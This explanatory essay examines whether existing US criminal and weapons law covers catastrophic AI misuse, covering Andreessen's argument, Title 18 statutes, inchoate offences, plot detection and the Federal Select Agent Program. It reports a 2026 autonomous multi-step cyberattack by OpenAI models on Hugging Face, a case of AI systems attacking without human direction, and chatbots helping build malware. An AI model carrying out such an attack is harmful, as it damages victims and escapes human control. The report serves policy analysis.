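# Do Existing Criminal and Weapons Laws Already Cover Catastrophic AI Misuse?

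## What the argument says

The existing-law argument holds that special rules against catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are unnecessary because criminal law already prohibits making a biological weapon, committing terrorism and breaking into computers, whatever tool the offender uses. Catastrophic misuse means using an AI system to cause mass casualties or very large damage, for example with an engineered pathogen or an attack on a power grid. The proposed rules would mostly apply to developers, the companies that train and release AI models. A typical rule would require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. Opponents of AI safety legislation have made the argument mostly in the United States, notably against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have placed such duties on developers of the largest models.

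### Andreessen's version

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), makes the argument in a few lines of "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay published on the firm's website in June 2023. He discusses five commonly cited risks of AI and rejects four of them (that AI will kill humanity, ruin society with harmful content, cause mass unemployment or produce crippling inequality). He accepts the fifth, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, and has no doubt that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will all benefit. Fortune (2023) reported on 6 June that the essay was an attempt to debunk all five risks, which is slightly inaccurate.

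Andreessen calls a preemptive ban on AI futile. Plutonium is hard to come by, but AI is math and code that anyone can learn from free online courses and open-source software. Enforcing a ban, he argues, would take something like a world government that monitored every computer. One of the two measures he proposes instead is to rely on existing law: "Create a bioweapon? That's a crime. Commit a terrorist act? That's a crime." He also lists hacking into the Pentagon and stealing from a bank. The authorities should prevent these crimes when they can and prosecute them when they cannot. He says "We don't even need new laws" because he knows of no proposed bad use of AI that is not already illegal. If somebody identifies one, he says, legislators can ban that use.

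The other measure is to use AI for defence. Andreessen anticipates the objection that preventing AI-assisted crime would mean banning AI, and he replies that the abilities that make AI dangerous in the wrong hands also make it a powerful tool for people whose job is to stop attacks. He wants them to use it for cyberdefence, biological defence and hunting terrorists.

Andreessen also ranks prevention above prosecution in this passage, but his account of how prevention would work relies on technology and says little more about law. He is arguing against a ban on AI. He doesn't discuss rules that would leave a model on the market but require the company to test it or report serious incidents. The closest he comes is an earlier complaint that big firms capture the regulations reformers write, as he thinks the big banks did after the 2008 financial crisis. That may be a good reason to distrust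 AI regulation, but it doesn't bear on whether bioterrorism is already a crime.

### Three premises and two conclusions

Written out as premises, the existing-law argument runs like this:

1. The catastrophic acts are already crimes.
2. Those laws, when the authorities enforce them, do the preventive work that law can do.
3. Rules aimed at the technology add little and cost much.

Premises 2 and 3 depend on a distinction between acting before a harm and acting after it. A city that licenses a restaurant's kitchen and inspects its fridges is using ex ante rules, which are duties that apply before anyone has fallen ill. If the food then poisons diners, they can sue for damages and a prosecutor may bring charges. This is ex post enforcement, meaning punishment or compensation after the event. Ex post enforcement can also prevent harm, because an owner who fears a ruinous lawsuit will keep the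 fridge cold without any inspector. But this works only if the owner expects to be sued or punished and wants to avoid it.

Andreessen says little about either of these premises, but his firm has since supplied much of the case for them. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI with a hammer. The law punishes people who hurt others with hammers, but lawmakers do not set up a separate regime to dictate how manufacturers make them. He also argues that a large company can put dozens of lawyers and engineers on compliance and a startup cannot, so rules on development hand the market to incumbents. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* adds that ex post enforcement is the norm in most areas of US law, and calls regulating development a "bank shot", an indirect way to address harms that prosecutors can pursue directly. The guide suggests that a government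 that wants less fraud will do better to prosecute fraudsters than to ask everyone who builds a tool that might be used for fraud to write an assessment of that risk.

The hammer comparison has some force because most tools do reach the market without a licence, but it doesn't describe how governments treat all technology. US regulators approve new drugs and aircraft designs before companies may sell them, and they set safety standards for car manufacturing. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, cited these precedents in 2026 when he called for binding regulation of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). The history therefore doesn't settle whether an advanced AI model is more like a hammer or more like a drug.

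The phrase "no new laws" is also ambiguous. The weak version of the existing-law argument is that legislatures don't need to create new crimes, and the strong version is that they don't need to impose new duties on developers. Premise 1 is enough for the weak version, because if building a bioweapon is already a serious felony, a second statute against building one with an AI system's help would change very little. Premise 1 doesn't support the strong version, because a duty to test a model before release applies to the developer rather than the terrorist, takes effect earlier, and covers different conduct. Similarly, cities inspect restaurant kitchens even though deliberately poisoning diners is already a crime.

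Perault's essay shows how easily one version of the argument can turn into the other. He writes that complex rules on model development "will not change whether a criminal is held liable" for using AI to commit fraud or violate someone's civil rights. He is right, but supporters of a testing duty have a different aim. They want to reduce the chance that the model helps the criminal or that the crime succeeds, and we can learn almost nothing about that from the criminal's liability.

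To reach the strong version, then, a proponent needs premises 2 and 3, and these are claims about quantities. A crude expected-value sum makes this plain. Let *H* be the damage from an attack, *C* the yearly cost of a developer duty, and Δ*p* the amount by which the duty lowers the yearly probability of an attack. The duty is worth having when

Δ*p* × *H* > *C*.

With invented numbers: if the attack would do a trillion dollars of damage and the duty costs a hundred million dollars a year, the duty pays for itself once it cuts the yearly probability by more than one in ten thousand. Existing law enters this sum in just one place. By deterring or stopping some attackers it has already lowered the probability, and a new duty can remove only what is left. If the laws on weapons and terrorism had already pushed the yearly risk below one in ten thousand, the duty in this example could never be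 worth its price. If they had left it at one in a thousand, the duty would need to remove only a tenth of it. The existence of a statute doesn't tell anyone which of these is the real situation. (The sum also ignores everything a duty might cost in lost innovation, which proponents of the argument consider the larger part of *C*.)

The firm's evidence for premise 2 comes from less severe harms. Perault and the liability guide write about fraud, discrimination, deceptive business practices and intimate images shared without consent. These are serious wrongs, but the offender is often an identifiable business with money, the victim survives to complain, and a court can at least order compensation. Andreessen's list includes bioweapons and terrorism. An argument that works well for fraud may not work for these, and neither piece argues that it does. The guide concedes that liability rules become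 "paper tigers" without agencies that have the expertise, money and staff to enforce existing law. Perault also acknowledges that prosecutors may need technical training before they can bring these cases.

The firm no longer defends the strong version without qualification, if it ever did. a16z's later *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* still puts punishing harmful uses first, and asks the Justice Department to map how existing law works in AI cases and recommend fixes for any gaps. But it also suggests that a federal office test AI models for their usefulness in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and for any ability to evade human control. It would even accept requiring developers of the more powerful base models to publish who built the model, when they released it, the period its training data cover, its intended uses, the kinds of input and output and the languages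 it supports, and its terms of service. A regulator could not learn from these disclosures whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

### Permissionless innovation

The preference for punishing harms over preventing them predates AI. It belongs to a school of thought about technology policy that its adherents call permissionless innovation, which Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, has done much to define. In a 2017 talk that he posted on the blog Technology Liberation Front, he said it means that "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default". Unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, it should go ahead, and society can deal with any problems later. Thierer argues that policy should rest on evidence of concrete potential harm rather than worst-case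 hypotheticals, and that when government must step in, flexible ex post solutions are "almost always preferable" to ex ante controls.

"Permissionless innovation" means innovation without needing the government's permission. *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"* (Truth on the Market, 2014) makes this point against readers who took the phrase as a licence to ignore private contracts. Thierer still expects courts and general statutes to deal with abuses, and he has told a House committee that "we already have many enforcement tools to address AI harms". The existing-law argument nearly follows from this outlook. If people are free to experiment by default and the law punishes specific abuses, then the question for any new technology is whether the law already covers its abuses. Andreessen says that for AI it does.

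Permissionless innovation also supplies the most serious defence of premise 3. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), Thierer criticises its rival, the precautionary principle, under which innovators must show that a technology is safe before they may use it. He argues that this principle causes unseen losses, because some products never appear and nobody learns from trying them. He adds that rules written in advance can restrain developers over problems that never arise and miss unforeseen problems that only experience reveals. This last point is awkward for supporters of developer duties, because developers can only test for dangers that somebody has thought of.

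The same essay contains an exception that bears directly on catastrophic misuse. Thierer reserves the most extreme precautionary controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". On this ground he accepts that governments have long restricted certain weapons, and must limit nuclear and chemical technologies even in civilian hands. In an interview, R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, he gives nearly the same list but joins it with "and". The "or" version covers any technology that could help someone start a pandemic, since a pandemic is catastrophic and irreversible, whereas the "and" version also requires the harm to be highly probable and immediate. The two sides dispute whether AI makes a biological attack probable. Thierer seems to lean towards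 the stricter reading for most of AI. He puts autonomous weapons inside the exception but says that the vast majority of AI-enabled technologies are nothing like a hand grenade. However, his test applies to the most extreme controls, and a duty to run tests and report the results is much milder.

The exception exists because dealing with problems after they occur assumes that society can still fix them. The Los Angeles Times column lists cases where the United States did regulate after the fact. Physicians had identified black lung in coal miners by the middle of the nineteenth century, but federal oversight of the coal dust that causes it began in 1969. The Securities and Exchange Commission was created five years after the stock market crash of 1929. Miners and investors suffered heavily, but the country got through these delays, and the resulting rules drew on real experience. The first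 engineered pandemic might kill millions of people, so the usual case for trial and error is weakest here.

Thierer (2025) made part of this argument in his testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*. He said that states should police harmful uses of AI after the fact, through laws that apply to everyone, and that Congress should override state rules on the most advanced models. He wanted a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to oversee the safety and security of those models, and he said Congress could consider "light-touch" transparency requirements or tailored liability rules. He objects mainly to regulation by state legislatures and to heavy rules, and he leaves room for some duties on developers.

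### AI that acts on its own

Andreessen's essay treats five risks separately, and its claim about existing crimes answers only the one about bad people. He first dismisses the danger that an AI system might itself set out to kill people as a "category error", arguing that AI is code that people build, own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. Every offender in the later passage is therefore a person or a government. It would be unfair to object that his version overlooks crimes that no human planned, since he had already argued that there would be none.

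Others have since applied the argument to a kind of case that Andreessen had set aside as impossible. In 2026 OpenAI models took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026), an opinion piece in a conservative outlet that opposes new AI regulation, calls the company the victim of what others have described as the first major, fully autonomous, multi-step AI cyberattack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, nonetheless told Politico in September 2026 that he was not sure anyone needed to "reinvent the wheel", because the legal system for cyberattacks already works well and mainly needs enforcement, with some adaptation to AI. His view carries some weight because his company was the victim. But anyone making the existing-law argument about this attack has to explain whom a prosecutor should charge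 when no person meant the break-in to happen.

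## Which catastrophic acts are already crimes

Premise 1 of the existing-law argument, that the catastrophic acts are already crimes, is the easiest of the three to check because anyone can read the statutes. Most federal crimes are in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. For a typical offence, a prosecutor must prove both an act and a mens rea, or guilty state of mind. The table lists both for the sections most relevant to catastrophic misuse, along with the maximum sentence for a first offender. Judges often impose far less.

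| Section of Title 18 | Act | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175(a) | Making, acquiring, holding or transferring a biological agent, toxin or delivery system as a weapon, or helping a foreign state or organisation to do so; attempts, threats and conspiracies | Knowledge, plus a purpose that is not peaceful | Life |
| 175(b) | Possessing an agent, toxin or delivery system whose type or quantity no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies | Knowing possession | 10 years |
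| 175b | Possessing a listed agent while barred or unregistered; transferring one to an unregistered person | Knowledge; for transfers, reasonable cause to believe is enough | 10 years for barred people, otherwise 5 |
| 175c | Making, acquiring, holding or using smallpox virus without federal authority | Knowledge | Life, with a minimum of 25 years |
| 229 | Making, acquiring, holding or using a chemical weapon, or helping someone else to | Knowledge | Any term of years; death if the act kills someone |
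| 831 | Holding, using, smuggling or stealing nuclear material in ways the section lists; threats, attempts and conspiracies | Intent or knowledge, depending on the act | 20 years; life for some offences that cause death or serious injury |
| 2332a | Using a weapon of mass destruction, or threatening, attempting or conspiring to | None in the text; courts normally read in knowledge | Life; death if someone dies |
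| 842(p) | Teaching how to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or distributing such information | Intent that it serve a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that the recipient intends this | 20 years |
| 2339A | Giving money, goods, training, expert advice or other support for a listed crime, including the biological, chemical and nuclear offences | Knowledge or intent that the support is for such a crime | 15 years; life if someone dies |
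| 1030(a)(5) | Damaging a computer by sending it code or commands, or by breaking into it | Intent to cause damage for the gravest version; recklessness or an intentional break-in for lesser ones | 10 years; 20 for serious injury; life for death |

Andreessen's examples are all serious federal crimes. The weapons offences can also apply abroad. Section 175, for instance, covers acts anywhere in the world when the offender or victim is a US national.

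The U.S. Code's definition of "weapon of mass destruction" is both broader and narrower than the term suggests. It includes any "destructive device", such as a grenade or a homemade bomb, as well as biological, toxic and radiological weapons, but it doesn't include software, however damaging. Computer attacks therefore fall mainly under section 1030, which has milder penalties. A first offender who deliberately wrecks the computers of a large part of the economy, without hurting anyone, faces at most ten years on that count. A loss of 5,000 dollars is enough to qualify for that maximum, and a loss of billions doesn't raise it. The total sentence could be longer, because prosecutors can charge several counts and a separate section on damaging energy facilities allows 20 years. Still, the law punishes a purely economic catastrophe much less severely than one that kills.

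### Purpose and quantity

The two halves of section 175 cover different people. Under 175(a), a prosecutor must prove that the defendant held a biological agent "for use as a weapon". The section defines that phrase to include possession for anything other than preventive, protective, research or other peaceful purposes, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the defendant had chosen a target or a date.

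Under section 175(b), prosecutors don't have to prove the defendant's purpose. The jury decides whether the type and quantity of what he possessed make sense in the circumstances. Suppose the police find a dangerous culture in a garage, and its owner says he merely collects such things. They find no diary, manifesto or accomplice to prove that he meant to hurt anyone. He has still committed the lesser offence if no hobby or research project could reasonably account for what he has.

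The opposite case is a scientist who plans an attack with material she works with every day. The type and quantity look normal, so 175(b) may not apply, but her purpose brings her under 175(a). The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from such a scientist, who worked legitimately with the bacterium at an army laboratory. He died before a trial could test that conclusion.

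Congress built this coverage in stages, usually after somebody had exposed a gap in the law. Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, obtained plague bacteria by post in 1995. Possession alone was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had ordered them. Congress added attempts, threats and conspiracies to section 175 in 1996, and the quantity offence in 2001. In 1996 Congress also found that no federal criminal statute gave adequate protection against hazardous radioactive material below weapons grade, according to the notes to the nuclear section of the U.S. Code. In these cases Congress did roughly what Andreessen recommends, which is to ban a harmful use once somebody identifies it. But this worked because the people who exposed the gaps had not killed thousands.

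### From a question to a release

Most of these statutes apply before anyone is hurt. Lawyers call such crimes inchoate offences, and they include attempt, conspiracy and possession of something for use as a weapon. For an attempt, federal courts require intent and a "substantial step", meaning conduct that goes beyond preparation and strongly confirms the intent.

A would-be attacker who begins by asking a chatbot for help has probably committed none of the offences in the table. He possesses nothing, and a question is usually too preliminary to be the substantial step that an attempt requires. Section 842(p) applies only to the person who teaches. Conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people. If he had asked a friend with a biology degree, and the friend had agreed to help, both would have been guilty at once of conspiring under section 175(a), whose text doesn't require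 any further act. (The nuclear conspiracy offence in section 831 does require one.) An attacker who needed a knowledgeable accomplice therefore had to commit a crime to recruit one. If software can supply the knowledge, he no longer has to, and there is no accomplice who might report him to the police.

In 2025, a man blew up his car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Federal prosecutors charged Daniel Park with material support for shipping the bomber an explosive ingredient. An FBI affidavit in the case said the bomber had also asked an AI chat program about explosives. Shipping the ingredient was a crime if Park knew what it was for, but asking the questions was not a crime by itself.

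The government has one civil tool at this stage. Under 18 U.S.C. § 177, it can obtain an injunction against the mere "preparation" of a biological weapons offence. But officials must first learn of the preparation, and someone planning mass murder may not obey the injunction.

Next he orders materials. If he tries to buy the pathogen or toxin itself, he has very likely completed an attempt under 175(a), whether or not the seller can deliver. Cheng Le, a New York man, tried to buy the poison ricin on the dark web in 2014. The seller was an FBI agent who sent him a fake, and a jury convicted him of attempting to possess a toxin for use as a weapon. An attempt is harder to prove when someone orders ordinary laboratory equipment, because thousands of people buy it for honest reasons and the purchase has to confirm the buyer's intent. A saved conversation in which the buyer explained his aim was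 not a crime when he typed it, but it can make an ambiguous order a substantial step.

When he then tries to produce the agent, the case against him is strong even if he is incompetent. Section 175(a) covers anyone who "develops" an agent as a weapon, so he need not succeed. If a court thought his efforts fell short of development, they would still be an attempt, and it is generally no defence to an attempt charge that his method could never have worked. Once he has a viable agent, he could also be charged with possessing it under 175(b), and under 175b if it is on the government's list and he has not registered. He already faces up to life in prison, even though nobody has fallen ill.

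Someone who releases a pathogen to infect people has used a weapon of mass destruction under section 2332a. If anyone dies, the offender faces the death penalty under that section, along with murder charges under state law. A release that infects nobody is still an attempt.

So the law on biological weapons makes him a criminal at three of the four steps, and at two of them before any harm. Supporters of AI rules sometimes overlook this and talk as if criminal law applies only after people have died. But these offences let the police act only if they find out in time, and they barely cover the first step.

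### Four gaps

Asking a model how to build a weapon, while intending to build it, is a good answer to Andreessen's challenge to name a bad use of AI that is still legal. If Congress criminalised the question, the statute would have to separate people by intent before they had done anything else to reveal it. A student, a novelist, a worried parent or a vaccine researcher might ask in the same words. The Supreme Court has also long held that the First Amendment protects a right to receive information as well as to give it.

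The second gap concerns agents that appear on no list. Section 175b covers only "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the Department of Health and Human Services has listed by regulation, and those on a similar agricultural list. Congress created the section after the attacks of September 2001 and tied it to the department's list, according to a U.S. House of Representatives report on a 2019 amendment. In 2004 Congress amended 175b to cite the list by its section numbers in the federal regulations, but the department's final rule then used different numbers, which left part of the list outside the statute. A federal judge in Georgia noticed the mismatch in 2018 and dismissed a charge of unregistered possession of ricin. Congress corrected the reference the following year, and section 175b in the current U.S. Code cites the whole of the relevant part of the regulations.

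A newly engineered pathogen could be missing from the list, since nobody can list what does not yet exist, but section 175 would still cover it. The definition of a biological agent there covers any microorganism that can cause death or disease, and it expressly includes bioengineered and synthesised components. Possessing a listed agent without registration is itself a crime, whereas with an unlisted agent the prosecutor also has to prove a hostile purpose or persuade a jury that no peaceful purpose justifies the possession.

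Carelessness is the third gap. Suppose an amateur biologist modifies a virus out of curiosity, with an AI system's help, and accidentally starts an outbreak. Because his purpose was peaceful, he has not violated section 175 if the type and quantity of virus suited his project. State manslaughter law might reach him if he was reckless enough, but the federal weapons statutes mostly won't, because Congress wrote them to cover knowing conduct. Recklessness appears in only two places in the table. Section 831 uses it to raise the sentence for someone who has already mishandled nuclear material on purpose, and the middle tier of section 1030(a)(5) applies it to someone who has already broken into a computer. Likewise, a developer that carelessly releases a dangerous model has not knowingly given anyone a weapon.

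One exception is that a laboratory commits a crime by passing a listed agent to an unregistered person if it had reasonable cause to believe that the person was unregistered. That standard is close to negligence, and Congress applied it to people who are mostly honest but hold something dangerous. The registration requirement applies before any harm occurs, so part of the existing law that the existing-law argument relies on already regulates the technology itself.

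The fourth gap is in computer crime. Section 175(b) punishes possessing a biological culture without a peaceful justification, but section 1030 has no matching offence for destructive software. A person can write malware capable of shutting down a water system and keep it on his laptop without violating section 1030. He breaks the law when he uses it, tries to use it or conspires with someone else to use it. There are decent reasons for this, since security researchers routinely write and keep such code. But computer law therefore covers less of the preparation for an attack than biological law does.

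### Publishing instructions

Section 842(p) is the closest thing in US law to a ban on weapon-making information, and Congress deliberately made it narrow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), the bill took three Congresses to pass, partly because of First Amendment concerns. The Justice Department helped it pass by reporting that terrorist "cookbooks" were easy to obtain on the Internet and elsewhere.

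The U.S. Code sets out two forms of the offence. In the first, the speaker teaches or publishes information with the intent that somebody use it for a federal crime of violence, and need not know who will receive it. In the second, the speaker gives the information to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime. The speaker need not want the crime to happen. Jarrett Smith, a US soldier, pleaded guilty under this section in 2020 after giving bomb-making instructions online to people including an undercover FBI agent.

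Neither form of the offence covers someone who posts accurate instructions on a public website knowing only in a general way that some reader may misuse them. Most of what a chemistry textbook contains falls outside both forms for the same reason, as does a lot of less reputable material.

Congress had little freedom to draw the line elsewhere. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish people for advocating lawbreaking unless they mean to incite imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. A manual on a website rarely meets this test, because it is unlikely to lead to a crime right away. Courts have instead treated some instructions as help in committing a crime. In the best-known case, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the families of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed.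 A federal appeals court let the suit go ahead. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals and knew that some would use the book. That concession mattered a great deal to the result, so a publisher who conceded nothing would be in a much stronger position.

Nuclear weapons are the exception because the Atomic Energy Act lets the government control the design information itself, wherever it comes from. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although the author had drawn on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Biology has no equivalent law. Creating one would be difficult because of the First Amendment and because much of the relevant science is already in journals.

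Section 842(p) also covers only explosives and weapons of mass destruction, so it doesn't apply to teaching someone to write destructive malware, even if the teacher knows that the student plans an attack. Prosecutors would then turn to conspiracy or to aiding and abetting, which makes a person who helps commit a crime guilty of it too. In a shorter summary of the same law, the Congressional Research Service suggests these charges for instructions that 842(p) might not cover, such as how to escape after the crime.

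### *Bond v. United States*

The Supreme Court has also shown that broad wording in a weapons statute does not guarantee broad coverage. Section 229 bans chemical weapons, which the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* (2011) defines very broadly. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals by acting on their life processes. It counts as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Read literally, the law makes drain cleaner a chemical weapon when someone intends to hurt a neighbour with it.

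After learning that her husband had made her close friend pregnant, Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread irritant chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and front doorknob at least 24 times over several months. The friend usually spotted the chemicals, and her only injury was a minor burn to her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and she received a six-year sentence. At the Supreme Court, the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* opened with the statutory definition of a chemical weapon, and the government had a strong case on the wording alone.

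The Court ruled for Bond unanimously in 2014, though the justices gave different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, held that section 229 does not reach a purely local crime like hers. He reasoned that states traditionally punish assaults, and that courts should not assume Congress meant to take over that role unless it clearly says so. He added that an ordinary speaker would not call what Bond did chemical warfare. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the statute plainly covered her conduct, but would have held that Congress had no constitutional power to reach it.

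*Bond* changes little for catastrophic misuse. Roberts wrote that the decision would not disturb the government's power to prosecute assassination, terrorism and acts that could cause mass suffering. In 2018 a federal appeals court rejected Cheng Le's argument that his ricin order was a local matter like the crime in *Bond*. The decision matters more for small chemical attacks, where prosecutors may have to rely on state law.

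### Other countries

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 and joined by almost every country, obliges each member state to prohibit and prevent the development and possession of biological weapons on its territory. It leaves the details to national law, which in the United States is Section 175. Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has also required all states to outlaw such weapons in private hands, though national legislation remains uneven.

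Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 resembles section 175(b) but carries a much heavier sentence. Anyone who develops, acquires or keeps a biological agent of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification can go to prison for life. Germany's War Weapons Control Act bans biological weapons and also punishes negligent violations with up to three years in prison. Someone who acted with similar negligence in the United States might not face federal weapons charges.

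Britain and Germany also go further in restricting information. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, or to view it online, without a reasonable excuse. Germany punishes obtaining certain instructions in order to commit a serious violent offence against the state. Neither law mentions chatbots, and it is still uncertain how courts will apply them to a chatbot's answers. But both laws show that legislatures can criminalise earlier steps towards an attack when the constitution gives them more room. This places some burden on people who read about terrorism for other reasons.

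### How far premise 1 holds

Premise 1 is true of anyone who knowingly makes, holds or uses a weapon, and for biological weapons it is true well before an attack. That is enough to support the weak version of the existing-law argument. Congress could fix most of the remaining gaps, such as the lack of a malware offence, with short amendments.

The gap at the first step is different because US law deliberately protects the exchange of knowledge, and for good reasons. A chatbot is also most useful to an attacker at this step. Legislators who want to reduce that help will find it hard to do so by creating new offences for the people who ask, and would have to focus on whoever supplies the answers.

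## Stopping an attack before it happens

Preparing a biological or chemical attack is already a crime, so defenders of existing law have a good reply to the charge that criminal law acts too late. But the police have to find the plotter first, and how they do that matters as much as what the statutes prohibit.

Most investigations start with a tip, which may come from a relative, an informant, a foreign intelligence service or a seller who thinks an order looks odd. Each FBI field office has a weapons-of-mass-destruction coordinator, whose job includes getting to know local laboratories and chemical suppliers so that they call when something worries them. Agents can then watch the suspect, but they generally need a warrant to search his home or read his messages, which requires probable cause to believe that they will find evidence of a crime. The inchoate offences help here too, because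 police would struggle to get a warrant to look for a toxin if holding it as a weapon were legal until someone used it.

Agents can also pose as sellers, as they did with Cheng Le, the New Yorker who tried to buy ricin. They can send a harmless substitute, which lets the buyer complete the offence without putting anyone at risk. A defendant may claim entrapment, but the claim fails if he was already willing to commit the crime when the agents approached him. These operations probably also deter some other buyers, since anyone selling poison on the dark web could be an agent.

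### Plots that failed early

In June 2018 police in Cologne arrested Sief Allah H., a Tunisian supporter of Islamic State who had made ricin in his flat. He had bought more than 3,000 castor seeds, the raw material for ricin. A foreign intelligence service noticed the online purchases and alerted the German authorities. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

William Krar, a Texan with ties to anti-government militias, had sodium cyanide and the acid needed to turn it into poison gas. In early 2002 he mailed forged identity cards to a militia member in New Jersey, but the parcel went to the wrong address, and the family who opened it called the police. The FBI searched Krar's property in 2003 and found the cyanide along with dozens of pipe bombs. He pleaded guilty to possessing a chemical weapon and received just over 11 years in prison. Investigators never established what he meant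 to attack.

The third case involved AI. Japanese police arrested Ryuki Hayashi in May 2024 for making malicious software with the help of several chatbots. He had no professional background in computing and hoped to make money from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Police came across the program while investigating him for an unrelated SIM card fraud, and they found no sign that he had used the program. Japanese law, unlike section 1030, punishes making malware as well as using it, so police didn't have to wait for an attack to arrest him.

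No AI company seems to have played a part in any of these arrests, and two of the plots predate modern chatbots. In a separate case in June 2025, OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia whose conversations with ChatGPT involved gun violence. Its staff considered contacting the police but decided that the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. US federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but it places no similar general duty on them to report signs of a planned attack, so companies largely decide for themselves whether to do so.

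### How much depends on luck

A misdelivered parcel exposed Krar, and police cannot plan for that kind of luck. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* similarly describes the American record of intercepting dangerous biological material as "defined more by luck than by design". Unlicensed laboratories, for example, have operated until someone found them by accident. In Reedley, California, a city code officer discovered one in 2022 after noticing a garden hose running into a supposedly vacant warehouse.

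Police can also miss a large group. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of its Tokyo building in 1993. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody identified the bacteria at the time. Nobody fell ill, because the strain was too weak to cause disease. In March 1995, two days before police planned to raid its compound, the cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

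We only hear about the plots that somebody noticed, so a list of early arrests says little about how many the police would catch. A simple model at least shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a plotter must deal with *n* outsiders, such as suppliers, helpers and people he asks for advice, and each has a probability *q* of becoming suspicious and telling the police. If these probabilities are independent, the police hear about him with probability

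1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *q* at 20 per cent and five outsiders, this comes to about 67 per cent. If a chatbot answers the questions he would have put to three of them, only two remain and the figure falls to 36 per cent. If one of those two is a supplier who must check every order and catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones, the figure rises to 84 per cent.

I invented these numbers only to show the direction of the effect, and a careful plotter would lower every *q*. The company that runs the chatbot might also be an outsider who notices, as OpenAI did in 2025, but not if the plotter runs a downloaded model on his own computer. Still, if AI reduces the number of people a plotter has to talk to, those who remain matter more, and so do any rules about what they must check.

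### Plague by post

US weapons law does require suppliers to make certain checks, and the most important of these rules go back to the case of Larry Wayne Harris. In 1995 Harris, who worked for a testing laboratory in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a Maryland organisation that supplies microbes to researchers. He used the letterhead of a laboratory he had made up and his employer's registration number. The supplier posted him three vials. Harris then phoned to complain about slow delivery, and the staff became suspicious and contacted federal health officials. Police found the vials in the glove compartment of his car.

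Harris said he was researching defences against an invasion of plague-infected rats from Iraq. He pleaded guilty to the fraud charge and got 18 months' probation.

In 1996 Congress widened the weapons offence and ordered the Department of Health and Human Services to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. From 1997 a laboratory had to register before it could send or receive a listed agent, and the sender had to check that the recipient had registered. Under this rule, the supplier would have had to turn Harris down regardless of his intent.

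The FBI arrested Harris again in 1998, in Las Vegas, after an informant reported that he was carrying weapons-grade anthrax. The material was a harmless vaccine strain, and prosecutors dropped the weapons charge. An early arrest always carries some risk of such a mistake, because the police act before anyone knows exactly what the suspect has.

### The Federal Select Agent Program

The 1997 rules covered only transfers, so a laboratory that already had anthrax and never sent it to anyone didn't need to register. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the registration requirement to every laboratory that possesses or uses a listed agent. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture now jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces these rules.

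A laboratory that wants to work with one of the sixty or so listed agents and toxins must say which it will hold, where, and for what purpose. It must also appoint a compliance official and write security, safety and emergency plans. The FBI checks everyone who will have access against criminal, immigration and terrorism databases. The law bars several groups from access, including people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives and unlawful drug users. For the most dangerous agents, such as anthrax and the Ebola virus, the laboratory must also assess whether each person is suitable and keep watching for warning signs.

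The government inspects laboratories before granting or renewing a registration, which lasts up to three years, and may also inspect them unannounced. Laboratories must keep an inventory, get approval before each transfer, and immediately report any theft, loss or release.

All of this applies to people who have done nothing wrong. It also costs money, and some laboratories gave up or destroyed their collections rather than comply. The programme is weakest against a trusted scientist with a clean record. It also does little to stop someone who builds a pathogen from pieces. The rules generally cover a virus's genetic material only when it can produce infectious virus by itself, so most shorter fragments fall outside them.

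### Export controls on information

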